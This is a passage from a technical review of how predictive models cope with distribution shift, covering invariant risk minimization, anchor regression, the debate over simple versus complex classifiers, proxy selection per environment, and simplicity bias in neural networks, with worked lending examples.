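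Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, ask when IRM finds the stable features. In their model, stable features have a fixed relationship with the label, while environmental features have one that varies. They give the learner unlimited data from each training environment, so any failure comes from the objective rather than from small samples. For linear models, IRM recovers the right classifier if there are more training environments than environmental features, and otherwise it relies on environmental features. It would therefore fail for a lender with data from five countries and twenty unreliable proxies. With so few environments, a classifier that uses only environmental features can even have a lower training error than the ideal one.

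For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that some classifiers nearly satisfy the IRM objective and behave almost exactly like the ideal classifier in training, but behave like an ERM classifier on almost all cases from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental features' relationship to the label reverses there, accuracy falls to almost zero. The proof doesn't show that training must produce such a classifier. But these classifiers score almost the same as the ideal one on the IRM objective, so a good score is weak evidence of robustness. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their results to several later variants of IRM.

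### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, gives up protection against unlimited shifts to gain accuracy under smaller ones. It is a method for linear models. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, describe it as a way to trade robustness against accuracy with the help of anchors, which are outside variables that drive the shifts. Region could be an anchor for a lender. The method then minimizes

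(average squared error within regions) + γ × (average squared regional mean error).

The first term measures the errors that remain after subtracting each region's mean error, and the second measures the mean errors themselves. With γ = 1 the two add up to the ordinary squared error. A larger γ protects against shifts that resemble those between the training regions but are up to √γ times as large. As γ grows without limit, the method requires a mean error of zero in every region, much as the stability tests do.

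Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with many proxies has a within-region error of 1 and a squared regional mean error of 0.25, while a model with only causes has a within-region error of 2 and no regional error. The totals are 1 + 0.25γ and 2, so the model with proxies has the lower error until γ reaches 4. The lender therefore has reason to drop the proxies only if it expects shifts more than twice as large as those it has seen. A designer may have no good basis for estimating the size of future shifts, but the minimax theorem also assumes something about it, that shifts may be infinitely large. Zuo and Wang cite results that other predictors can beat causal ones when shifts are bounded, which fits the finding that models restricted to causal features often fail to outperform ERM in practice.

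### Small gains that drift away

The parsimony argument does not require anyone to identify causes. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, starts from diminishing returns. Suppose that every feature has correlation τ with the outcome and every pair of features has correlation ρ. His formula for the share of the outcome's variance that d features explain simplifies to

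d × τ² / (1 + (d − 1) × ρ).

If every feature has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with each other feature, one feature explains 25% of the variance in the outcome, two explain 33%, five 42% and ten 45%, and adding more can never explain over 50%. Later features add little because they mostly repeat information in the earlier ones. Hand argues that added complexity in general has diminishing returns, since the first simple model captures the main pattern and leaves less for each refinement to improve.

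To check this, he took ten public datasets and compared linear discriminant analysis, a weighted-sum method from 1936, with the best result he could find in the literature. The linear method achieved between 85% and 100% of the best method's improvement over always guessing the most common class. On one dataset, that guess was wrong 76% of the time, the linear method 8.3% and the best method 1.4%.

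Simple classifiers may also hold up better under drift. Complex classifiers gain their last few points of performance by fitting fine details of the training distribution, and Hand expects those details to change sooner than the main pattern. His evidence comes from 24-month personal loans that began between 1993 and 1997 at a large British bank. He trained a linear classifier and a decision tree on 2,500 of the first 5,000 customers and tested both on every second customer up to the 60,000th. The tree had the lower misclassification cost at first, but its lead began to shrink at around the 40,000th customer. The bank could not have used either model until about then, because it had to wait two years to learn which of the first 5,000 customers would repay.

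This was a real test of distribution shift, which makes it more relevant than the ten datasets. But it is a single case, and Hand reports that the complex model's lead vanished, not that the simple model clearly won. It also doesn't compare few features with many, because both models received the same 17. Hand uses "simple classifier" to mean one with a simple form, such as a weighted sum.

Part of Hand's argument even favours spreading weight over many features. He quotes the statistician Bruce Hoadley's warning that variables and their relationships may change, "so don't make any variable dominant". Hand connects this with the flat maximum effect, in which quite different weights produce similar scores when features are positively correlated. If five features all have correlations of 0.6 with one another, their plain average has a correlation of at least 0.68 with any other weighted average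 of them. A lender could then replace one dominant weight with five equal ones with little loss of accuracy.

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, one of the replies to Hand in the same journal, interpreted the ten datasets differently. On six of them the linear method made at least 45% more errors than the best method, and on one it made nearly six times as many. A postal service whose address reader makes twice as many errors pays twice as much to redirect letters, however much better than guessing both readers are. Friedman also denied that older methods are safer under drift. Most modern methods have a regularization setting, which limits how closely they fit the training data, and a designer who expects drift can set it higher than the value that performs best in validation. Older methods limit the fit by a fixed amount, and there is no reason to think that amount is right.

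Hand accepted much of this in his reply, *Rejoinder* (2006). He agreed that error ratios may be the right measure for problems that hardly change, such as reading postcodes, and that heavier regularization is one answer to drift. But he saw no reason to expect a heavily regularized modern method to do better when nobody knows how much regularization a future shift requires. He also wrote that adding well-chosen extra features is often the best way to improve a classifier dramatically, so he should not be counted as a supporter of small feature sets.

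Stine (2006), in *Comment*, showed that adding features does not always bring diminishing returns. He constructed four features that are equally correlated with the outcome but whose noise cancels when they are added together. One feature explains 3% of the variance, two explain 11%, three explain 24%, and all four explain 100%. A designer who stopped at three would miss most of the signal. Stine argued that invented examples can support either side, and he asked Hand for more evidence from real applications.

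Stine had such a case himself when he helped a company build a classifier to pick out promising job applicants, which again meant waiting two years to see who succeeded. By then the economy had changed, different people were applying, and the company had rearranged its application form to emphasize the questions the model relied on. The model performed disappointingly, and Stine doubted that any model would have done well. It is hard to see how fewer features would have helped when the company had altered the most important ones.

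### Rules with one or two features

Direct evidence for small feature sets comes from comparisons of very short rules with larger models. In *Elaboration on Two Points*, Holte (2006) revisits his 1993 study, in which one-feature rules did surprisingly well against full decision trees. According to Hand, the rules were about 3 percentage points less accurate on most of the datasets. A later study added two-level trees, which apply one test and then a second that may depend on the first result. These were more accurate than the trees built by C4.5, a leading program at the time, on 4 of the 15 datasets.

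The benefit of a second level depends on the dataset. On one dataset, always guessing the most common class was right 55.5% of the time, a one-level tree 85.5% and a two-level tree 84.2%, so the second level did not help. On another, the figures were 52.2%, 66.1% and 86.9%, so the second level added more than the first. Holte recommends starting with the simplest rule and using a more complex one only if the simple one is inadequate. All of these accuracies come from cross-validation, which tests on a random part of the same dataset, so they do not measure robustness to distribution shift.

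Holte addresses one kind of shift, in which only the frequency of each class or the cost of each type of error changes. A designer can then calculate in advance how two classifiers will compare. On Japanese credit data, his one-feature rule and C4.5 had equal expected costs at one mix of frequencies and costs. The rule had the lower expected cost on one side of that point, and C4.5 did on the other. So neither the simple nor the complex model is generally safer under this mild form of shift. Holte notes that the method does not cover shifts within a class, such as a change in which phones defaulters own.

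In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended a different kind of simple model, which he called an improper linear model. A designer chooses sensible features, puts them on a common scale and adds them up with equal weights instead of fitting the weights to data. In tasks such as predicting students' grades, these models beat expert judges and often did about as well on new cases as models with weights fitted by regression. Hand's flat maximum effect explains why. Dawes's work supports choosing features carefully, but equal weighting is the opposite of relying on one or two of them.

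In the 2017 paper *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions*, Jongbin Jung and colleagues describe a procedure called select-regress-and-round. It picks a few features, fits a regression to them, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers, so a person can add up the score in their head. The researchers applied it to judges' decisions about whom to release before trial. A rule based on the defendant's age and past failures to appear in court did about as well as random forests trained on all the available features, and they found similar results in 22 other domains. In these comparisons, too, the held-out test cases came from the same data as the training cases.

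The best-known example is a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The COMPAS questionnaire has 137 items. Using records of about 7,000 defendants from Broward County, Florida, Dressel and Farid trained a linear classifier on only two features: age and number of previous convictions. The classifier was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS.

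This shows that a long questionnaire can add very little, but it provides almost no evidence about robustness. Dressel and Farid trained and tested their classifier on random parts of the same county's records, whereas COMPAS was a ready-made product for use in many places. A fair test of robustness would have compared the two on records from another county or a later decade. The stability argument doesn't support these two features in particular, either. The number of previous convictions reflects how people behave, but also how often the police stop them and how readily courts convict them. If a county stopped prosecuting minor drug offences, the same number of convictions would describe a different group of people, and a classifier with only one other feature would have little else to rely on.

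## The case for deciding proxy by proxy

Supporters of many signals and of a few causes both choose a model's inputs once, before deployment. The third position is that no fixed choice is best, because the same proxy can help in one environment and do harm in another. Zuo and Wang make this case most clearly, using a model small enough to work through by hand.

### A proxy for an unrecorded cause

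Suppose that an outcome Y has two causes, C₁ and C₂, and the lender records only C₂. It also records a proxy X, which both causes influence:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + noise, and X = C₁ − C₂ + noise.

The causes and the two noise terms are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. In an invented example, Y is how far a borrower falls behind on payments, C₁ is the insecurity of their job, C₂ is the size of the instalment and X is their mobile data use. People who fear for their jobs use more data looking for new ones online, and people with large instalments use less to save money.

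The best prediction of Y from C₂ alone is C₂ itself. This leaves out C₁ and the noise in Y, each with variance 1, so the mean squared error is 1 + 1 = 2. If the lender also uses X, it can estimate C₁. Adding C₂ to X gives C₁ plus noise of the same variance, so the best guess of C₁ is half that sum, and the best prediction of Y becomes 1.5 C₂ + 0.5 X. The remaining error comes from half of C₁, half of the noise in X and all of the noise in Y, so the mean squared error is ¼ + ¼ + 1 = 1.5.

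Now the lender uses both models, unchanged, in a region where jobs are less secure and the mean of C₁ is 2 higher. The model with C₂ alone misses the whole increase, and its error rises to 6. The model with X misses only half, and its error is 2.5, so the proxy helps more than before. If instead a faulty tracking script adds noise of variance v to X, the error without X stays at 2 and the error with X becomes 1.5 + v/4, so the proxy hurts once v exceeds 2.

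Zuo and Wang's general formula covers all of these cases. Let β be the weight on X from training, s²(X) and s²(C₂) the variances in the new environment, and m the change in the mean of C₁. Then

error without X − error with X = 2β − β² × (s²(X) − s²(C₂)) + β(2 − β) × m².

In the example, β is ½ and the variances before any shift are 3 and 1, so the proxy saves 1 − ½ = 0.5. The mean shift adds ¾ × 4 = 3 to this saving, and noise in X subtracts v/4. More variation in instalments doesn't affect the saving, because it raises both variances equally. The last term is never negative, so a change in average job security can only make the proxy more valuable.

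Training on some environments with a noisy X lowers β, which makes predictions less sensitive to noise in X. At β = ¼, the proxy hurts only if the added noise has a variance above 6, but the error in a clean environment rises from 1.5 to 1.625.

Searching for stable features doesn't help here. If job security differs between the training regions, even the instalment fails the stability test, although it is a true cause. No set of recorded inputs passes, so there is no set to which the minimax theorem applies. A method that then falls back on predicting the average does worse in every environment than one that uses C₂ alone.

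Including X makes the relationship more stable, but not completely stable. When the mean of C₁ shifts by m, the expected outcome given C₂ and X shifts by m/2, compared with m given C₂ alone. *When Shift Happens* (2025) proves more generally that if environments differ in the distribution of a hidden cause, adding informative proxies for that cause reduces concept shift. The paper offers this as an explanation for Nastl and Hardt's finding that models with all features tend to outperform models with only causal features on ordinary tabular data. The theory does not cover the faulty tracking script, which breaks the link between the proxy and the hidden cause.

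### Choosing the features again in each environment

A lender can calculate the variances in the formula without repayment data, as soon as applications arrive from a new region. When the formula is unknown, Zuo and Wang's algorithm, environment-adaptive covariate selection, learns a rule of this kind from data.

1. Pool the labelled data from all training environments and fit one predictor for each subset of the features. With C₂ and X there are four subsets, including the empty one, whose predictor is the overall average.
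2. Summarize each environment's inputs without looking at the outcomes. In the example, the summary u consists of the standard deviations of C₂ and X and the correlation between them.
3. Measure the error R of every predictor in every training environment.
4. Train a selector, such as a small decision tree, that turns a summary into a weight g for each subset. The weights sum to one, and a selector may put all the weight on one subset.
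5. In a new environment, summarize a batch of unlabelled cases, then predict with the highest-weighted predictor or with the weighted average of them all.

Step 4 minimizes

average over environments e of [ sum over subsets z of g_z(u_e) × R_e(z) ].

Because this method uses the errors themselves, and not just which subset came first, confusing two nearly equal subsets does little harm. The lender doesn't need to know which features are causes. If it knows some, it can require them in every subset, but this can backfire when a recorded cause is correlated with an unrecorded one. For tables with hundreds of columns, where trying every subset is impossible, a variant gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on the environment.

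Zuo and Wang tested the algorithm on their own model, using 60 test environments that shifted the mean of C₁ or added noise to C₂ or X. In the standard setting, the algorithm trained on 20 environments for each kind of shift, with 100 cases per environment.

| Training conditions | Adaptive choice | Always C₂ only | Always C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.11 | 3.38 | 2.29 |
| Shifts up to half as strong as in testing | 2.10 | 3.49 | 2.33 |
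| No shifts at all | 2.42 | 3.83 | 2.42 |
| 5 environments per kind of shift, very noisy outcomes | 2.80 | 3.52 | 2.49 |
| 5 cases per environment, very noisy outcomes | 3.96 | 4.08 | 3.34 |

The algorithm handles shifts stronger than those in training because it only has to learn when the proxy starts to fail. It cannot learn this if the proxy never failed in training, and when data are scarce and noisy it does worse than keeping the proxy. The standard row also supports using many signals, because always keeping X achieves most of the improvement over C₂ alone, and adapting the choice adds a little more.

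An alternative is to let every weight change with the summary, so that the model gradually relies less on X as X gets noisier. Zuo and Wang call this a contextual predictor, and in the standard setting its error was only 1.81. But it has far more to learn, and with eight irrelevant features added, its error rose to 3.02, compared with 2.15 for the adaptive choice.

The two real applications gave modest gains. One predicted hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from temperature, feels-like temperature, humidity and wind speed, treating each of 730 days as an environment. The adaptive choice had a mean squared error of 33.78, about 4% below the 35.08 of ordinary regression on all four features. The contextual predictor had a lower error still, at 30.37. Invariant causal prediction found no stable subset of features in any of the five rounds of testing, so it always predicted the average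 and had an error of 47.44.

The other application predicted the logarithm of individual income from US census records with 590 columns, treating the states and Puerto Rico as environments. The adaptive choice scored 0.6140, the contextual predictor 0.6134 and ordinary regression 0.6165. These differences are much smaller than the variation between groups of test states, which had a standard deviation of about 0.02. Alaska looked unlike any training state. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary with a fixed one, the contextual predictor's error there was 24.11, compared with 0.89 for the adaptive choice and 0.78 for ordinary regression.

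Anchor regression did no better than the adaptive choice on either dataset. Cross-validation set its γ to 1 on the bike data, which is ordinary regression, and to 0.5 on the income data, which gives even less protection against shift. So there was little sign in either dataset that extra robustness would help.

Adapting a model to a new environment doesn't require changing its features. *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (2024) uses the same kind of income records but weights the training data by source. Most states resemble California more than they resemble Puerto Rico, so adding Puerto Rican records without these weights makes predictions for those states substantially worse.

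### Different shifts that look the same

Suppose average mobile data use in the new region is 2 higher than in training. Perhaps jobs are less secure there, or a phone company has cut its prices. The applicants' recorded inputs look the same in both cases, but the lender should keep the proxy in the first case and drop it in the second. Extra variance in X is ambiguous in the same way. The errors with the weights from the clean training data are as follows.

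| What changed | What the inputs show | Error with C₂ only | Error with C₂ and X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of C₁ is 2 higher | Mean of X is 2 higher | 6 | 2.5 |
| Mean of X is 2 higher for another reason | Mean of X is 2 higher | 2 | 2.5 |
| Variance of C₁ is 4 higher | Variance of X is 7 instead of 3 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise in X has 4 more variance | Variance of X is 7 instead of 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

Zuo and Wang prove that no rule based on unlabelled inputs can choose correctly in both members of such a pair. Because all the variables in the model are normally distributed, the two shifts produce identical distributions of C₂ and X, so a larger batch of applicants would not help. The contextual predictor has the same problem. In simulations of these pairs, the algorithm's error fell between those of the two fixed models.

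The lender needs outside knowledge, such as news of the price cut. Without it, the lender can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. In this example, wrongly dropping X leads to a loss of 3.5 and wrongly keeping it leads to a loss of 0.5, so the lender should drop X only if it is at least 87.5% sure that the phone company is responsible. That threshold is specific to this model, but the asymmetry is a reason to be slow to discard a proxy for an important hidden cause.

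### Assuming that only the hidden cause changes

Several methods avoid the ambiguity by making assumptions. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) assumes that environments differ only in how common each value of the hidden cause is. Everything else, including the proxy, keeps the same relationship to that cause. Its example is two hospitals whose patients differ in demographics that affect both the X-ray images and the diagnoses.

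Their method looks for a "bridge" function of the proxy and the other inputs whose average matches the expected outcome in every training environment. A stripped-down example has phone type as the proxy and no other inputs. Suppose that 2% of high earners and 10% of low earners default, and that 80% of high earners and 40% of low earners own iPhones. The lender has no record of income. It sees only that 70% of applicants in one region own iPhones and 4% default, while the figures in another region are 50% and 8%. It solves

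0.7a + 0.3b = 4% and 0.5a + 0.5b = 8%,

which gives a = −2% for iPhones and b = 18% for Android phones. Neither number is anybody's default rate, but their average is right wherever the assumption holds. In a third region with 60% iPhone owners it is 6%, which is correct, because half the people there must be high earners.

If cheap second-hand iPhones then raise ownership in that region to 70%, the prediction falls to 4%, even though incomes and defaults have not changed. The prediction is wrong because the method treats the change in the proxy as a change in the hidden cause.

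Even when the assumption holds, the lender needs at least k training environments and a proxy with at least k categories if the hidden cause has k categories. For a continuous hidden cause, Tsai and colleagues show that no finite number of environments guarantees the right answer, although the method worked in their experiments with only two environments. *Scalable Out-of-distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (2024) adapts the classifier more directly, using an estimate of how common each value of the hidden cause is in the new environment. This approach may also fail if the hidden cause is not discrete.

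Proxies may also be too crude to distinguish some values of the hidden cause. In *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026) prove that the right predictor can still be recovered if the training environments mix the distinguishable groups of values in sufficiently different ways. Their method also collects additional proxies where it is most uncertain and uses a few labelled cases from the new environment. Under the strongest shift in one synthetic test, its error was 0.40, against 0.73 for ordinary training that also used a few such cases and 1.09 for Tsai and colleagues' method. On census inputs the errors were closer, at 0.132, 0.158 and 0.150 respectively. But even for the census data, Rahiminasab and colleagues generated the hidden cause, the proxy and the outcome so that the shift acted only through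 the hidden cause, and the tests therefore provide little evidence about proxies that break.

### Splitting a proxy into stable and unstable parts

It may be worth keeping only part of a proxy. In *Causal Information Splitting*, Mazaheri, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) consider tables in which every recorded input is a proxy for a hidden cause or effect of the outcome. A good proxy reflects hidden factors such as causes of the outcome, and including it makes predictions depend less on the environment. A bad proxy reflects a hidden effect of the outcome that the environment also changes. An ambiguous proxy reflects both kinds of factor.

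Researchers trained a classifier on US census data from 2019 and tested it on data from 2021. It predicted whether people earned over $50,000 from only three inputs: education, commute time and enrolment in Medicaid or similar public assistance. Education was a good proxy, but the pandemic disrupted the other two because many people began to work from home and Medicaid let people stay enrolled who would otherwise have lost coverage.

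To extract the stable part of commute time and Medicaid status, they used those two inputs to predict education. They trained one model on high earners and another on low earners, then gave both models' predictions to the final classifier together with actual education. They separated the groups because, among people with the same outcome, a good proxy should carry no information about the bad hidden factors. Whatever helps predict education within one group should therefore come from the stable part.

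Average accuracy across nine states in 2021 was 69.8% with the extracted features, 68.8% with all three raw inputs and 69.2% with education alone. But the ranking varied by state. The raw inputs were best in four states, including California and New York, while the extracted features were best in three and tied with education alone in Texas. This variation supports the view that no fixed set is best, but Mazaheri and colleagues chose the three inputs to make the pandemic's effect stark. The theory also requires that an ambiguous proxy can be separated into parts from each hidden factor, and someone must first know the subject well enough to label a few proxies as good or bad.

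### Relearning what an unstable feature means

Zuo and Wang's discrete selector can drop a proxy whose link to the outcome has reversed, but it cannot use the reversed link for prediction. Eastwood and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, use such links without labels from the new environment. They guess each new case's label from the stable features, then train a new classifier to predict these guesses, called pseudo-labels, from the unstable features.

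The pseudo-labels are often wrong, so the result needs a correction. Let ε₀ and ε₁ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that the pseudo-labels get right, which the method can estimate without new labels. Then

P(true label 1 | unstable features) = [ P(pseudo-label 1 | unstable features) + ε₀ − 1 ] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1).

Suppose the pseudo-labels are right 75% of the time for both classes, and in the new environment they are 1 in 30% of the cases where an unstable feature is 1. The formula then gives a (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 10% probability that the true label is 1 in those cases, so the feature is now strong evidence for a label of 0. The last step adds the log-odds of this probability to those of the stable prediction and subtracts the log-odds of the overall rate of 1s, which would otherwise be counted twice.

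Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with one stable feature that was right 75% of the time. An unstable feature was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% in the test environment. ERM relied on the unstable feature and scored 9.9%, IRM relied on the stable one and scored 74.9%, and the method scored 89.2%, close to the maximum of 90%. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, the method scored 88.1%, compared with 89.9% for a model trained on labelled data from the test environment.

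The correction assumes that the stable and unstable features are independent among cases with the same label. Otherwise the pseudo-labels' mistakes would be linked to the unstable features, and the fresh classifier would learn those mistakes too. In one synthetic test that violated this assumption, the method still scored 88.6%, perhaps because the violation was weak in the test environment.

The gains on ordinary images were smaller. When the test pictures were sketches and the training pictures were in other styles, the method scored 71.8% and ERM 65.4%, but for photographs the scores were 95.8% and 93.0%. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, all the methods performed about equally once properly tuned. The method also has to start from a stable predictor whose probabilities match the true frequencies. In Zuo and Wang's example, a change in average job security leaves the lender without such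 a predictor.

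## Whether a model given many features uses them

The argument for giving a model many features assumes that the trained model will spread its weight over them. Ordinary training (ERM) does not guarantee this. If one feature already brings the training error close to zero, little error remains for the others to reduce, so they may end up with almost no influence, even if they would be valuable after a shift. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with neural networks and images, because researchers can put two features into every image and test which one a network responds to.

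### Networks that ignore half the picture

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built images by joining a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired the digit zero with a car, and the other paired the digit one with a truck. Either half is enough to identify the class almost every time. A network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate.

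They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images, then shuffled either the digits or the vehicles among the test images. Shuffling the digits lowered the AUC from 1.00 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. Shuffling the vehicles left it at 1.00, so the networks had not used the vehicles. Researchers call this simplicity bias, the tendency of training to produce models that rely on the simplest features that predict the label.

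Neural networks trained on synthetic data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each fully predictive, still used only the simple one. In another test, the simple feature alone allowed at most 95% accuracy, while any one complex feature allowed 100%. The networks scored about 95%, so simplicity bias can reduce accuracy even without a distribution shift.

Some common defences also failed on the synthetic data. Randomly switching off 5% or 10% of a network's units during training made no difference, though Zhang and Bottou used a much higher rate of 90%. Ensembles still ignored the complex features, as did networks given adversarial training (training on inputs altered to cause mistakes). Ensembles improved accuracy when all the features were equally simple. This fits Lin and colleagues' results on combining different shortcuts, since averaging can only combine features that at least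 one model has learned.

The thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* had some success in recovering neglected features. It studies spectral dynamics, or how the singular values and vectors of a network's weight matrices change during training. These values and vectors describe how much a matrix stretches its input and in which directions. The thesis trains networks in several rounds while restricting how the weights may change. Networks from later rounds contained substantially more information about pictures from CIFAR, the source of the cars and trucks. But in a further out-of-distribution test, ensembles trained this way did not appear to beat ordinary ensembles, and none of the thesis's other methods for making ensembles diverse beat ordinary ones in language modelling.

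### Simple features and repeated features

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight cuts needed to separate the classes with that feature alone. If everyone below a certain income defaults and everyone above it repays, one cut on income is enough. If the youngest and oldest borrowers default and those in between repay, separating them by age takes two cuts.

In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues study networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer and features that are independent among cases with the same label. They prove that if exactly one feature separates the classes with a single threshold, and training converges, the network depends on that feature alone, no matter how many others could separate the classes with several thresholds.

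Real images do not have such tidy features, so Morwani and colleagues looked for a few directions in the input that determine the predictions. In one dataset, Waterbirds, which pastes photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, three directions were almost enough to determine them. Replacing everything else with values from another image changed 6.8% of predictions, while replacing those three changed 36%.

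A network can also learn a feature and then give it little weight. In *Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022), Addepalli, Nasery and colleagues trained a network to distinguish ones on reddish backgrounds from fives on greenish ones. Its last layer received 32 internal features, of which 26 closely tracked colour and only four tracked shape. Its accuracy was 99.9% in distribution and 59.1% when the colours were random.

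The repetition matters because of how the last layer chooses its weights. When the classes are separable, gradient descent on a linear layer slowly approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every training case a margin of at least 1. In Addepalli and colleagues' example, two features are equally informative and their weights must add up to 2. With one copy of each, the cheapest solution is a weight of 1 on both. If the first feature appears d times, the cheapest solution puts 2/(d + 1) on every copy, so that

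total weight on the repeated feature = 2d/(d + 1), and weight on the other = 2/(d + 1).

By the same reasoning, 26 copies of colour and four of shape would give colour 87% of the total weight. Keeping squared weights small helped in van der Maaten and colleagues' method because it spread the weight over different signals, but here it gives the most weight to the signal with the most copies. A lender with ten columns that reflect income and one that reflects job security could have the same problem.

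Addepalli and colleagues also measured how much of the neglected information a network had learned. They paired each of the ten digits with one of ten kinds of CIFAR picture and processed the two halves separately. When they replaced the digit's internal features with an average, the network's accuracy was 51.9%. Retraining the last layer on data with shuffled digits raised it to 65.1%, and training the whole network on such data gave 88.5%. So the original network had learned more about the pictures than it used, but much less than it could have.

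Their remedy penalizes the network when its internal features cannot be reconstructed from its outputs. The last layer then has to preserve information about all of the features, and extra copies of a feature bring no advantage. Retraining only the last layer this way raised accuracy without the digits to 59.1%, and then refining the internal features too raised it to 68.1%. Neither step required data with shuffled digits.

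### Shortcuts in easy tasks

A preference for simple features cannot explain every shortcut. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, consider tasks in which a single threshold on the stable feature separates the classes perfectly, while the spurious feature predicts the label only most of the time. For example, shape could be +1 for every cow and −1 for every camel, and background could be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, with most cows on grass and most camels on sand. The max-margin classifier ignores the background in this example, but classifiers trained on real images often use it.

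One reason is a geometric skew. A larger set of images contains more unusual cows, so a classifier needs larger weights on shape to give every image a margin of 1. Much smaller weights are enough for the few images of cows on sand and camels on grass. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller overall by using the background to help classify the majority and putting only small weights on shape for the rest.

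Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority images alone, divided by the size needed for all images. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's weight w satisfies, in simplified form,

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

If r is 1, w cannot be positive and the shortcut disappears. If r is 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Moving a cow from grass to sand then lowers its margin by at least 1.2, so the model misclassifies any cow that had a margin of 1.

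The other reason is a statistical skew, which comes from stopping gradient descent after a limited time. Suppose the background matches the label in a fraction p of the images. The first steps change the weights on shape and background in the ratio 1 to 2p − 1, or 1 to 0.8 if p is 0.9. Later steps could correct this, but they get smaller as the errors shrink, so the background's influence relative to shape falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time. Halving that influence therefore requires squaring t, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

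To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues made a balanced dataset, then duplicated the images whose spurious feature matched the label until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no new images, so the geometry of the data stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data were nevertheless more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature than networks trained on the balanced data. According to the theory, a linear model trained on these easy tasks does not rely on the spurious feature if the data has neither the geometric skew nor this imbalance.

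### How much data it takes to abandon a shortcut

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as compression. Imagine sending the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a model and then spend a few more bits on each label that the model does not predict with certainty. For a model p and N training examples,

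total cost = L(p) + N × average of −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a coin toss costs one bit per label. The hypothesis is that a network learns whichever model has the lowest total. With few examples the description dominates, so a crude shortcut wins. With many examples the errors dominate, and a complex model can pay for itself.

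Suppose a network must tell whether a digit is at least 5. Colour alone gives the right answer 75% of the time, shape alone 85%, and all the cues combined, including a watermark, 100%. If the predicted probabilities are accurate, a model that uses colour needs 0.81 bits per label to encode the labels, one that uses shape needs 0.61, and one that uses all the cues needs 0. The description lengths below are invented.

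| Model | Description | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 12,000 examples | Total, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 20 bits | 831 | 9,755 | 24,358 |
| Shape | 2,000 bits | 2,610 | 9,318 | 20,295 |
| All cues | 12,000 bits | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

The network would use shape only with between about 9,800 and 16,400 examples. With fewer examples it would use colour, and with more it would use the watermark, which fails if the next environment has different watermarks.

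Marty and colleagues tested the two switches separately. In the first test, colour was right 75% of the time and shape was always right. Small networks relied on colour at first and on shape once they had enough data. In the second, shape was right 85% of the time and colour had opposite meanings in two equally common environments. Each environment had its own 50 watermarks, so a network that memorized them could work out what the colour meant. With more data, the networks moved from shape to the watermarks and became less robust. Across all settings, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

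The theory also gives a reason for Shah and colleagues' result. The digits in their data predict the label perfectly, so a model that uses only the digits needs no extra bits to encode the labels. Including the vehicles would make the model's description longer without saving any bits, however much data there was.

These networks had only two hidden layers, and they switched gradually where the theory predicts a jump. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the training data could sometimes protect a model. This would be risky for a lender, who couldn't tell whether more data would help or hurt without knowing which features are robust.

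Removing simplicity bias would not be a good general policy either. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) varied the bias by learning new activation functions, which are the functions a network's units apply to their inputs. On four standard image classification datasets, the usual functions were already close to the best. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than tree ensembles, and learned functions closed the gap by making abrupt changes easier to fit. Simpler models did best on some of the tabular datasets and more complex ones on others. The study measured ordinary accuracy rather than robustness to shift, but its results suggest that findings about simplicity bias in images may not carry over to tabular data such as a lender's.

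### Retraining only the last layer

If a network has already learned the features it neglects, changing their weights may be enough to make it robust. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson first checked what networks learn from Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the training birds appear on a background that matches their type. A network's worst-group accuracy was 73.8% on the usual test images but 93.7% when the same kinds of birds appeared on plain grey. For a network trained with every bird on a matching background, the figures were 38.4% and 94.6%. Both networks could recognize the birds, but conflicting backgrounds caused them to make errors.

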